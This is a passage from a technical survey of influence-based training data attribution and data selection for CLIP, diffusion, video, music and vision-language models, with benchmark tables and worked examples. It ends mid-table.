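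The largest comparisons used CC12M, with 12 million image-text pairs, and 8.38 million pairs from DataComp-small, a noisier web collection. The next table shows the ImageNet accuracy of models trained from scratch on parts of DataComp-small, none of which were trained on ImageNet. SCLIP+NormSim is a two-stage filter that also favours images similar to the targets.

| Share of pairs kept | CLIP score | SCLIP+NormSim | InfCLIP |
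|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 7.3 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

Training on the whole pool gave an accuracy of 4.6 per cent. All runs had the same number of training steps, enough for one pass through the full pool, so a run on a fifth of the pairs used each pair five times. The accuracies are very low, and the advantage may shrink with longer training. On CC12M, where accuracy was higher, a tenth of the data chosen by InfCLIP gave 28.7 per cent, compared with 25.1 for SCLIP+NormSim and 10.1 for a random tenth.

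Part of this success comes from using ImageNet as both the target and the main test. Models trained on 40 per cent of CC3M scored 28.3 on matching images with captions from MS COCO when the data was selected by InfCLIP, and 32.0 when it was selected by the plain CLIP score. With a fifth of CC3M, using 5,000 MS COCO pairs as targets instead of the ImageNet classes raised the COCO score from 20.7 to 23.3 but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 14.7 to 10.8. Adding 100 COCO pairs to the ImageNet targets raised the COCO score to 22.6 and lowered ImageNet accuracy only to 14.5.

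In exchange for speed, InfCLIP does not estimate what would happen if a pair were removed. Its score depends on the teacher, the targets and the other pairs in the scoring batch, but not on the model being trained or its training run. The score therefore cannot explain why a particular CLIP model associates an image with a caption, and it does not predict a change in loss.

High-scoring pairs matter as a group. When Ki and Chung removed the highest-scoring tenth of CC3M and retrained, ImageNet accuracy fell from 16.4 to 9.2 per cent, whereas removing a random tenth lowered it to 15.0. InfCLIP and TracIn scores were also positively correlated, but this is weak support for InfCLIP because removing the pairs TracIn selected had no significant effect in the COCO test.

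For single pairs, influence scores can even be negatively correlated with the effect of removal. A variant called Self-InfCLIP adds up a pair's scores with the ten training pairs it interacts with most. Ki and Chung compared it with a measure of memorisation, the drop in a pair's own image-caption similarity when the model is trained without that pair. To reduce the computation, they left out 100,000 pairs at a time from a pool of a million. The rank correlation was −0.60, so pairs with high Self-InfCLIP scores tended to lose less similarity when they were left out, probably because the model learned the same thing from similar pairs.

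Self-InfCLIP is more useful for finding mismatched captions. Ki and Chung shuffled the captions of a tenth of these million pairs, then inspected the pairs with the lowest Self-InfCLIP scores first. They found the shuffled pairs faster this way than with the CLIP score or the memorisation measure.

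## Models that generate images, video and music

The training loss of a diffusion model has a separate term for each example, so the influence formulas don't need the changes that CLIP requires. But each term is an average over all noise levels and noise patterns, which researchers can only estimate by sampling. The resulting scores are noisy, and several of the most accurate methods for these models measure something other than the training loss.

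### Averaging over noise

To estimate the gradient for one image, an influence method computes it for K random draws of the noise and the time step, then averages the results. The random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many draws. With 100 draws for each of 100,000 images, the method computes ten million gradients.

Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*, measured how many draws a reliable ranking takes. They ranked training clips for Wan2.1, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, and compared each ranking with one based on 768 draws per clip. They also tested stratified sampling, which divides the range of noise levels into equal intervals and takes one draw from each, so that no part of the range is missed by chance. The correlations with the reference ranking were:

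| Draws per clip | Independent draws | Stratified draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 768 | 0.93 | 1 (the reference) |

A ranking based on four draws is almost unrelated to the reference. Stratified sampling takes practically no extra computation, and 64 stratified draws do about as well as 256 independent ones.

### D-TRAK's unexplained success

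TRAK needs an output function to take gradients of. The obvious choice for a diffusion model is the training loss. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced D-TRAK, which scores a training image z for a generated image z′ as

φ(z′)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z)

This is TRAK's formula without the factor that lowers the score of well-fitted examples. Surprisingly, the scores became more accurate when φ came from the gradient of a different function, the squared length of the predicted noise, ‖ε_θ(uₜ, t, y)‖². This function does not include the true noise, so it does not measure whether the prediction is right, and TRAK's derivation does not justify using it.

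The paper that introduced D-TRAK says it is hard to explain why the method outperforms TRAK or to know whether better choices exist. The gradients may partly explain the difference. If J describes how the network's output changes with its parameters, the gradient of the loss is 2Jᵀ(ε_θ − ε) and the gradient of D-TRAK's function is 2Jᵀε_θ. In a well-trained network, the error ε_θ − ε is small and largely random, while the prediction ε_θ is large and more stable. That would make D-TRAK's gradients less noisy, but it would not explain why their inner products predict the effects of retraining.

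*Diffusion Attribution Score* (DAS, 2024) replaces the loss in a more principled way, with an output function derived from the diffusion objective using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* compared the three methods on four image datasets. Each cell in the table gives the method's LDS, followed by its LDS with the learned weights described below.

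| Training images | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtBench-2 (art) | 0.184, 0.222 | 0.227, 0.252 | 0.305, 0.316 |
| Naruto (anime) | 0.146, 0.170 | 0.168, 0.179 | 0.187, 0.204 |
| SB-Pokemon (synthetic) | 0.107, 0.122 | 0.339, 0.351 | 0.336, 0.361 |
| CIFAR-2 (small photographs) | 0.085, 0.106 | 0.102, 0.122 | 0.127, 0.138 |

D-TRAK did better than TRAK on every dataset, but by a large margin only on the synthetic images. DAS was the most accurate on three of the four datasets and nearly tied with D-TRAK on the fourth. Even the best scores correlate only modestly with the results of retraining, partly because of seed noise.

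### Learned weights that separate subject from style

A picture can owe its subject to one set of training images and its style to another. An ordinary influence score combines the two. *Learning to Weight Parameters* separates them by giving each group of the network's parameters, such as a layer, its own weight:

score(z, z′) = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(z, z′)

Here sⱼ is the part of the original score that comes from parameter group j. The weights are learned without any information about which images are truly influential:

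1. Score the training images for a collection of generated images, with equal weights.
2. Treat the k highest-scoring training images as if they were known to be influential.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the average score of these k images relative to the overall size of the scores.
4. Rank the training images again with the new weights and repeat.

This usually takes less than a minute because the method computes every sⱼ in advance. The procedure is circular, since it learns from its own rankings, and the researchers acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the original method's biases. The LDS still rose in all twelve comparisons in the table.

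To get weights for style, the researchers generated the images in step 1 from prompts that named a style but no subject or background. They did the same for subjects and backgrounds. They tested the weights on Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, fine-tuned on 600 synthetic images, 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. They then generated pictures that combined all three elements, such as a watercolour of the Pokémon Eevee in a bamboo forest, and checked which training images ranked highest. The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-ranked images that shared each element with the picture. These results are for D-TRAK, on categories that weren't used to learn the weights.

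| Weights | Same subject | Same style | Same background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19.4 | 61.8 | 17.5 |
| For subject | 50.6 | 30.6 | 18.4 |
| For style | 15.2 | 73.0 | 10.9 |
| For background | 29.8 | 41.4 | 26.6 |

With equal weights, style dominates the ranking. The subject weights more than double the share of images with the right subject, but with the background weights, the top of the ranking still has more style images than background images. The test also assumes that the model learned each element from the training images labelled with it, and no retraining confirmed this.

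### Attribution by unlearning

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, took a different approach. Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a given example. In principle, one could unlearn each training image in turn and check whether the model gets worse at representing the generated image. For a dataset of 100,000 images, that would mean 100,000 rounds of unlearning. Wang and colleagues reverse the roles and unlearn the generated image instead, which takes only one round:

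1. Start from the trained parameters θ and a generated image z′ with its prompt.
2. Take one or a few steps that raise the loss on z′: θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹∇ℓ(z′; θ). Here N is the number of training images, α sets the step size, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which stands in for the curvature of the training loss.
3. Apply these steps only to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to the image.
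4. Compute every training image's loss before and after. The score of z is ℓ(z; θ′) − ℓ(z; θ).

The images whose losses rise the most rank as the most influential. Without the matrix F, raising the loss on z′ would cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model also forgets unrelated concepts. F prevents this by keeping the parameters nearly fixed in directions that matter for the rest of the training data. The original version, AbU, keeps only the diagonal of F.

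The layers chosen in step 3 may not suit other methods. *Learning to Weight Parameters* computed D-TRAK scores from one part of Stable Diffusion at a time, and scores from the key and value matrices in cross-attention had a lower LDS than scores from the layers that produce the attention output.

The method assumes a symmetry: if forgetting the generated image damages a training image, then forgetting that training image would have damaged the generated one. For very small steps this is exactly true. The loss on z changes by about

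(α/N) ∇ℓ(z)ᵀF⁻¹∇ℓ(z′)

which is an influence function with F in place of the Hessian. F is symmetric, so exchanging z and z′ makes no difference.

For larger steps, the symmetry no longer holds. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best fit was 4. With 1 as the query, a step size α/N of ¼ and F = 1, unlearning the 1 moves θ to 4.75 and lowers the loss on 10 by 4.22. Unlearning the 10 moves θ to 2.5 and lowers the loss on 1 by 3.38. The linear formula gives a reduction of 4.5 in both directions.

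### Testing by customisation and by retraining

In an early test of attribution on large image models, *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) created pictures with a known source. They customised more than 18,000 models using Custom Diffusion, a fine-tuning method that adds a new object or style to Stable Diffusion in about six minutes. About 6,900 of the models learned a single object from one ImageNet photograph, and the others learned an artistic style from seven or eight images on average. The models then generated over four million pictures, such as a particular cat in new poses or as a tattoo. For each picture, a good attribution method should rank the images used to fine-tune the model above random images from Stable Diffusion's original training data.

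Training an existing model on an added image avoids retraining a large model from scratch, but the model learns from that image differently than from an ordinary one. It trains on the added image last and intensively, whereas an ordinary training image is one of millions or billions. The generated picture also depends on the original training data, so an answer key that lists only the added image is incomplete.

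Wang and colleagues therefore also tested AbU more directly, by retraining. They trained a latent diffusion model on about 100,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO and used it to generate images as queries. For each query and each attribution method, they removed the training images the method ranked highest and trained a new model from scratch. If the removed images were influential, the new model's loss on the query should be clearly higher. The new model should also generate a different image from the same prompt and starting noise, because diffusion models trained separately on the same data usually turn the same noise into similar images.

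*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 110 queries. AbU+, the paper's improved version of AbU, approximates F with EK-FAC. The DINO and CLIP methods search for similar images using the features of existing image encoders. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures, and a lower value means the picture changed more.

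| Method | Time per query | Rise in loss × 1,000, 500 images removed | Rise in loss × 1,000, 4,000 removed | Similarity, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.785 |
| CLIP | 10 ms | 4.2 | 6.4 | 0.679 |
| DINO | 12 ms | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 3.8 min | 5.2 | 7.1 | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 47 s | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.644 |
| AbU | 2.3 h | 5.6 | 9.8 | 0.636 |
| AbU+ | 2.3 h | 5.8 | 10.7 | 0.580 |
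| Fast retrieval | 19 ms | 5.3 | 9.4 | 0.605 |

Removing random images also raises the loss, because the original model generated the query image and any other model fits it slightly worse. AbU+ had the largest effect on the loss, but AbU and D-TRAK were too close to separate. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, removing the images D-TRAK selected changed the pictures slightly more than removing those AbU+ selected. The simple DINO search did surprisingly well. Removing the 4,000 images it selected had a larger effect on both measures than removing the 4,000 TRAK selected.

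The comparison also casts doubt on the customisation test. The 2023 team used their dataset to tune CLIP and DINO features for attribution. In the retraining test, the tuned CLIP features were only slightly better than the originals (a rise of 6.9 instead of 6.4 with 4,000 images removed), and the tuned DINO features were no better. Learning to recognise the source of a customised picture therefore seems to help little in tracing images back to ordinary training data.

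### A fast search trained on slow scores

AbU+ takes more than two hours per query because it has to recompute the loss on every training image. Generating the picture takes about 20 seconds, and commercial services typically charge 5 to 10 cents for it. The fast retrieval system in the table trains a small network to imitate the slow rankings:

1. Generate 5,000 pictures. For each, find the 10,000 training images with the most similar DINO features.
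2. Rank these candidates with AbU+, which gives 50 million ranked pairs.
3. Train a small network on top of DINO image features and CLIP text features, so that the cosine similarity between a generated picture and a training image predicts the rank. One time in ten, use an image from outside the candidates and give it the worst possible rank.
4. Store the new features of every training image. Answering a query is then an ordinary similarity search.

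The search is about 440,000 times faster than AbU+ and 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK. With 500 images removed, it recovers about three-quarters of AbU+'s advantage over random removal. Without tuning, the same features gave a rise of 4.9 instead of 5.3.

The team then applied the system to Stable Diffusion and LAION-400M, a web dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. They collected 101 million ranked pairs for training and tuning. The tuned features predicted AbU+'s rankings better than the original ones did. This shows only that the fast system approximates the slow one, because retraining Stable Diffusion to check the rankings would have taken too much computation. Oddly, image features mattered most for the MS COCO model, while text features were essential for Stable Diffusion. The system learns only the order of the images, so its output doesn't show whether a picture depends heavily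 on ten images or slightly on ten thousand.

### Mirrored unlearning with consistent noise

*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reversal of roles but changes how the model unlearns and how the effect is measured. Its method, MUCS, fine-tunes a copy of the model on ordinary training data while raising the copy's loss on the generated image. Unlearning stops when that loss reaches 95 per cent of an untrained network's loss, so there is no need to guess the right number of steps for each image.

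To score a training image, MUCS compares its loss L₁ under the original model with its loss L₂ under the copy, for each of 100 noise draws, and averages

(L₂ − L₁) / (|L₂| + |L₁|)

Both models get the same noise, and so does every training image. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.10 with one noise draw and 0.50 with another, and unlearning raises both by 0.02. Comparing the models on the same draw gives 0.02 each time, while comparing them on different draws gives either −0.38 or 0.42. The division makes the change relative, so a rise of 0.02 counts for more when the loss was 0.10 (a score of 0.09) than when it was 0.50 (0.02). The noise levels follow the schedule that the model uses to generate pictures, minus the last 30 per cent, which mostly affects fine texture.

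In the test, Serrà and colleagues took 20 generated pictures at a time, removed the top 2 per cent of training images for each, retrained, and generated the pictures again from the same noise. They did this six times, for 120 pictures in total. The score is the probability that a picture generated after random removal is closer to the original than one generated after targeted removal. A method no better than chance scores 0.5. The figures below are averages over four measures of image similarity.

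| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DINO (version 2) | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| AbU | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

MUCS had the highest average on all three datasets, though its lead on COCO was small. Consistent noise mattered most, since the COCO average fell from 0.757 to 0.61 without it. Subtracting the losses instead of using the ratio lowered the average only to about 0.71.

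AbU's near-chance results conflict with the earlier test, in which it matched D-TRAK, but the two teams worked under different conditions. Serrà and colleagues wrote their own version of AbU, tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10, and used transformer models that work directly on pixels at 32 × 32 or 64 × 64. The original team used a latent diffusion model and retrained once per query. Noise may also matter, since Serrà and colleagues describe earlier unlearning methods as comparing losses computed with different noise draws. Nobody has yet run MUCS and AbU+ on the same model with each team's own code, so their ranking remains open.

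The images that any two methods ranked as most influential also almost never overlapped by more than 35 per cent. Combining rankings from MUCS, DINO, CLIP and prompt similarity raised the COCO average to 0.801 but lowered the CIFAR-10 average to 0.713.

### GUDA: the influence of a whole group

An artist who asks whether a model drew on their work is asking about a group of images. Adding up the scores of single images can give the wrong answer, because the effects of similar images overlap. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, define the influence of a group as the difference between two models' ability to explain a generated picture x:

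ELBO(x; trained on everything) − ELBO(x; trained without the group)

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a lower limit on the log probability that the model gives to x, and it is closely related to the noise-prediction loss. A positive difference means that the group contributed to the picture.

GUDA replaces the retrained model with an unlearned one. It needs no assumption of symmetry, because it unlearns the training group and not the generated picture. For a text-to-image model, it works like this:

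1. Take an image from the group together with its prompt, and replace the words that describe its style with those for another style. For instance, "energetic" and "dynamic forms" might become "grayscale" and "sketchy".
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model so that its prediction for the original prompt matches the full model's prediction for the altered prompt.
3. At the same time, keep the copy's predictions for all other groups close to the full model's.
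4. Repeat for each group, then compare the ELBO of any generated picture under the full model and under each copy.

GUDA's model copies only have to be made once. Murata and colleagues compared its results with those from models retrained without each group. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 2,048 generated images, GUDA's choice of most influential class matched that from retraining for 72.7 per cent of the images. The figure was 71.6 per cent for DAS, 66.2 for average CLIP similarity and 60.9 for D-TRAK. GUDA's lead over DAS is too small to mean much, but GUDA took two hours in total, compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining.

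The harder test used Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, 16 of which served as candidates. GUDA identified the same most influential style as retraining for 45.6 per cent of the pictures, compared with 33.8 per cent for CLIP similarity and 4.7 per cent for AbU. Random guessing would give 6.3 per cent. GUDA was only about five times faster than retraining (9 hours compared with 46), because the retrained models started from Stable Diffusion and needed only fine-tuning. Its agreement with retraining was mostly limited to the top of the ranking. The rank correlation over all 16 styles was 0.24, so GUDA would be a poor basis for dividing credit among many artists.

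### MOTIVE: tracing motion in video

In video, a training clip can be influential because of what it shows or because of how things move in it. Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, try to isolate the motion. The paper came out in January 2026, and its first author also led the work on ICONS. The method, MOTIVE, multiplies the loss at each point of a clip by the amount of movement there:

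1. A tracking model called AllTracker estimates how far each pixel moves between frames.
2. MOTIVE rescales these distances to run from 0 for the smallest movement in the clip to 1 for the largest. Distances of 0, 2 and 8 pixels become weights of 0, 0.25 and 1.
3. It shrinks this motion mask to the size of the compressed video code on which the model works.
4. It multiplies the squared prediction error at each point by the mask, averages the result, and computes the gradient.
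5. It projects the gradient to 512 numbers, normalises it, and takes the inner product with the query video's gradient.

The mask changes only the scores, so the model still trains on the ordinary loss. Because of the rescaling in step 2, the mask shows where a clip moves but not how much. Distances of 0, 0.02 and 0.08 pixels would give the same weights as in the example.

Clip length also distorts the scores, because longer clips tend to have larger gradients. Without a correction, the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with length. MOTIVE divides each gradient by the number of frames, but this has no effect on the final score because the normalisation in step 5 cancels any constant factor. Converting every clip to 81 frames at 16 frames per second reduced the correlation with length by 54 per cent. After this conversion, the top-ranked clips for a floating motion showed waves, surfing and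 floating objects, whereas without it they had nothing obvious in common.

Wu and colleagues selected fine-tuning data from a pool of 10,000 videos, using 50 query videos, five for each of ten types of motion, such as bouncing, rolling and free fall. As in ICONS, each candidate video gets one vote for every query on which it scores above a cutoff. They kept the 10% with the most votes. The table shows the dynamic degree, a benchmark measure of how much movement the generated videos contain, for two models after fine-tuning.

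| Fine-tuning data | Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | Wan2.2 (5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| All clips | 42.0 | 45.3 |
| Random tenth | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Tenth with the most movement | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| MOTIVE without masks | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| MOTIVE | 47.6 | 48.3 |

Training on the tenth of the data that MOTIVE chose gave better results than training on the whole pool, and much of the gain came from the masks. Choosing the clips with the most movement did not have the same effect. Motion smoothness, the other main target, hardly changed, staying at 96.3 for the smaller model and rising from 97.5 to 97.6 for the larger one. The test prompts covered the same ten types of motion as the queries, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of movement.

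Seventeen people also compared pairs of videos. They preferred MOTIVE's videos to the original model's in 74.1 per cent of comparisons. Against a model trained on all the clips, they preferred MOTIVE's in 53.1 per cent and the other model's in 32.1 per cent, and the rest were ties. They preferred MOTIVE's to those of a version without masks in 46.9 per cent, and the reverse in 33.1 per cent.

These results show that MOTIVE selects useful clips, but they are weaker evidence that its individual scores are accurate. To save computation, MOTIVE uses a single time step and a single noise draw for all clips. Wu and colleagues justify this with a correlation of 0.66 between the resulting ranking and one based on ten time steps. Bettencourt and colleagues used MOTIVE's loss on the same smaller model and found that even rankings from 16 draws had a correlation of no more than 0.41 with the full ranking.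 Voting across 50 queries and keeping a thousand clips probably averages out much of this error. Identifying which clip taught the model a particular motion would require many more draws.

### Music: influence without resemblance

Researchers have tested attribution less thoroughly on music than on images. Hu and colleagues found that influence scores for piano music can predict the results of retraining to some extent. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed study of larger models. It examines two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic. Both models produce music one token at a time, as a language model produces text, so researchers can compute the exact probability of any output without averaging over noise.

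Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 30,000 ten-second segments of openly licensed music, generated 480 pieces with each, and scored every segment for every piece with six attribution methods. They then split each standardised score into three parts. The global part is the segment's average score over all generated pieces. The group part is the segment's average score over a cluster of pieces with similar score patterns, minus the global part. The specific part is the remainder. For example, if a segment scores 4, 2, 1 and 1 for four pieces, and the first two pieces form a cluster, its global part is 2, its group part for that cluster is 1, and its specific part for the first piece is 1.

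If each score were specific to one generated piece, the global part would account for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in scores. It accounted for 14 to 65 per cent with TracIn, depending on the model, and 2 to 4 per cent with TRAK. Earlier researchers attributed examples that seem to influence everything to large gradients. But using cosine similarity, which removes the effect of gradient size, left the global share almost unchanged. The generated pieces' gradients partly point in a common direction, so segments aligned with it score highly for nearly all of the pieces.

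The three parts (global, group and specific) also correspond to real effects. The researchers removed the 3,000 segments with the highest global, group or specific scores, computed with either TRAK or a plain inner product of gradients, then fine-tuned again. In all four models, the pieces that each part was supposed to affect became less probable on average than after random removal. The changes were small, at most about 0.02 in log-probability per token.

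Influence did not follow musical resemblance. Two pieces in the same cluster had the same genre between 9 and 20 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance, and clusters based on timbre or harmony matched only slightly better. On this basis, the paper argues that a model can depend on a recording that its output does not resemble. A royalty scheme based on similarity would miss such recordings, while one based on raw influence scores would keep paying the owners of the same few segments whatever the model generated. A scheme that paid only for the specific part of the influence would depend on how the pieces were grouped. For TracIn and two simpler gradient methods, about half of the top 50 segments changed when the researchers grouped the pieces by genre instead.

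## Selecting instruction data for vision-language models

The main practical use of influence scores is choosing training examples. A developer starts with a candidate pool, such as the 665,000 examples of LLaVA-665K, and a budget, which is the number or share of examples to keep. The goal is a subset that trains a model about as well as the whole pool does. Most papers measure this by relative performance (Rel.), which is the score of the model trained on the subset divided by the score of the model trained on the whole pool, averaged across benchmarks. A Rel. of 100 per cent can therefore include losses on some benchmarks that are offset by gains on others.

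### LESS, the text-only starting point

Most gradient-based selection methods for vision-language models build on LESS, which Xia and colleagues designed for text-only models in early 2024. Its corrections for the Adam optimizer and for answer length are part of a four-step procedure:

1. Fine-tune the base model with LoRA on a random 5 per cent of the pool for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each. This is the warm-up.
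2. At each checkpoint, compute the Adam update for every candidate, shorten it to 8,192 numbers by random projection, and store it.
3. Collect a few examples of the skill the model should learn. Average their gradients within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject. A candidate's score for a subtask is the cosine similarity between its stored vector and this average, summed over the checkpoints and weighted by the learning rate.
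4. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, keep the top 5 per cent, and train the final model on them.

Computing the gradients for a pool of 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and the stored vectors filled 17.7 gigabytes. Selecting data for a new target then took less than a minute. The target sets were very small. For TyDi QA, a reading test in nine languages, LESS picked 13,500 training examples using nine questions, one per language.

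On that test, Llama-2-7B scored 56.2 after training on the 5 per cent of the data that LESS selected, 52.7 after training on a random 5 per cent and 54.0 after training on the whole pool. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, the scores were 50.2, 46.5 and 51.6, in the same order. Across three models and three benchmarks, the selected 5 per cent beat the full pool in five of nine cases. These models are now several generations old, but the result persuaded many researchers that gradients could guide data selection.

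LESS also selected different examples than a similarity search would. For one Bengali question, two similarity methods picked Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, one of which was hate-speech detection. LESS picked an English example that, like the Bengali question, required finding an answer in a passage.

Step 4 ranks candidates one at a time, so two copies of an example get the same high score, although the second adds little. This weakness matters most when the budget is small. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, cut the budget to 0.5 per cent, or 1,350 examples. With Llama-2-7B, LESS then scored 45.2 on MMLU, almost the same as random selection (45.0), though it still led by about two points on the other two benchmarks. A method that penalises similarity to examples already chosen, and adds up to ten synthetic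 ones, reached 47.9 on MMLU.

LESS's rule of ranking candidates by their highest score may also be a poor choice. Nayak and colleagues kept LESS's gradients but changed the selection rule. At small budgets, the rule that tended to work best was round-robin, which goes through the target examples in turn and adds the closest remaining candidate for each. LESS's rule did poorly on three of five text benchmarks. As the budget grew towards 10,000 examples, random subsets often did as well as the selected ones.

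### TIVE: dividing the budget by task

LESS needs examples of the target skill. In *Less is More*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wanted a method for vision-language models that needs only the pool of instruction data. They began by removing seven-eighths of one type of instruction at a time from a LLaVA-1.5 training mixture. Removing this much of the open-ended questions about images lowered the score on one benchmark by 8 per cent, and doing the same with multiple-choice questions lowered another by 7 per cent. Removing conversations about images made little difference on most benchmarks. So the pool contains a lot of redundancy, but more in some tasks than in others.

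Their method, TIVE, first decides how much of the budget each task should get. It trains a reference model on a small part of the pool (8 per cent in the main experiments) and computes the average self-influence of each task T:

difficulty(T) = (1/|T|) Σ ‖∇ℓ(z; θ)‖², summed over the examples z in T

TIVE gives each task a share of the budget proportional to the task's difficulty. With a budget of 100,000 examples, three tasks with difficulties of 6, 3 and 1 get 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples. Within a task, TIVE scores each example by the average cosine similarity between its gradient and those of all the other examples, then samples higher-scoring examples with higher probability.

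Large gradients can have causes other than difficulty. TracIn uses the same quantity, self-influence, to find wrong labels, so a task with many labelling errors could get a larger share. Tasks with one-word answers may also look harder than they are if the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, because short answers then tend to produce larger gradients. Xia and colleagues normalise their gradients for this reason.

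A model trained on the 15 per cent of the LLaVA-1.5 data that TIVE selected reached a relative performance (Rel.) of 100.3 per cent over eight benchmarks, compared with 95.2 per cent for random selection. It scored above the full-data model on four benchmarks and below it on the other four. Three other vision-language models reached between 98.0 and 100.5 per cent with the same share of the data.

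The exact figure depends partly on one erratic benchmark, the cognition half of MME. As the warm-up set grew from 2 to 32 per cent in TIVE's experiments, this score went from 285 to 321, 322, 282 and 317, with no visible trend. A 40-point change in this score moves Rel. by about 1.6 points, so 100.3 could easily have been 99. The lead over random selection is probably real, since it appears on all eight benchmarks.

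Much of the improvement came from how TIVE divides the budget. The next table shows the results of using only one part of the method.

| Selection | Science questions with images | MMBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| Example scores only | 68.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Task shares only | 69.8 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Both | 70.6 | 65.0 | 63.2 |

On two of the three benchmarks, choosing each task's share of the data and then picking examples at random within each task helped more than scoring individual examples.

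### ICONS, step by step

ICONS, short for influence consensus, returns to targeted selection but has to serve many targets at once. Wu and colleagues used ten benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5. The method works like this:

1. Warm up the model with LoRA on a random 5 per cent of LLaVA-665K, about 33,000 examples.
2. Compute the gradient of every example in the pool, and of a set of validation examples from each benchmark. Project each gradient to 5,120 numbers and scale it to length 1.
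3. For each benchmark, score every candidate by its average inner product with that benchmark's validation gradients. This gives ten scores per candidate.
4. For each benchmark, find the 80th percentile of the scores. Every candidate above it gets one vote.
5. Add up the votes and keep the fifth of the pool with the most.

The first three steps closely follow LESS. The voting is new, and it replaces LESS's rule of taking the highest score.

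Each benchmark's votes go to a fifth of the pool, so the average candidate gets two of the ten possible votes. If the benchmarks' votes were independent, about 12 per cent of candidates would get four or more and another 20 per cent would get exactly three. The cut-off would fall within the three-vote group, and which of those examples were kept would depend on a tie-breaking rule. The benchmarks are not independent, but ties must still be common because there are so few possible totals.

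### Why votes instead of sums

Suppose there are four examples, three tasks and room for two examples. The scores are:

| Example | Task A | Task B | Task C | Sum | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 7.7 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here each task gives a vote to the top half of its examples. Adding the scores keeps a and c, because the scores for task A are so much larger that the other two tasks barely affect the totals. Voting keeps b and c, which help with all three tasks, and drops a, which slightly harms two of them.

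ICONS normalises its gradients, so its scores are not accurate reductions in loss. If they were, and the aim were to lower the total loss, a would be the right choice. Rel. also gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever the scale of its scores, and votes fit that equal weighting better. But an example far above the threshold gets the same vote as one just above it, so an example that is extremely useful for a single benchmark will usually lose to one that is moderately useful for several.

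In the toy example, dividing each task's scores by their largest value before adding them would also select b and c, so the case for voting over rescaled sums has to come from experiments. The ICONS paper reports 98.6 per cent for voting and 95.3 to 97.1 per cent for the alternative rules. The project page gives slightly different figures, broken down as follows.

| How the scores are combined | Rel. (per cent) |
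|---|---|
| One score from all validation examples pooled together | 94.7 |
| Ranks within each task | 95.9 |
| Highest score on any task | 96.1 |
| Mean score | 96.4 |
| Mean after rescaling each task's scores | 96.8 |
| Votes | 98.6 |

Random selection reached 95.8, so most of these rules gained little from gradients that take a lot of compute to calculate. Pooling the validation examples did worse than random selection. Pooling lets benchmarks with many examples dominate the average.

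Selecting by mean score and by highest score gave subsets that overlapped by 99.9 per cent. This would be expected if a few benchmarks had much larger scores than the rest, as task A does in the example. Because the subsets are almost identical, the differences between their results give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Training on them gave Rel. values 0.3 points apart and scores of 1,422 and 1,471 on the MME benchmark. Voting's 1.8-point lead over the next best rule is larger than the 0.3-point gap, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence about noise.

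### What the selected fifth achieved

Wu and colleagues released the selected fifth of the pool as LLaVA-ICONS-133K. The table compares models trained on this subset, on a random fifth and on the whole pool.

| Benchmark | Content | Whole pool | Random fifth | ICONS fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | General questions about photographs | 79.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
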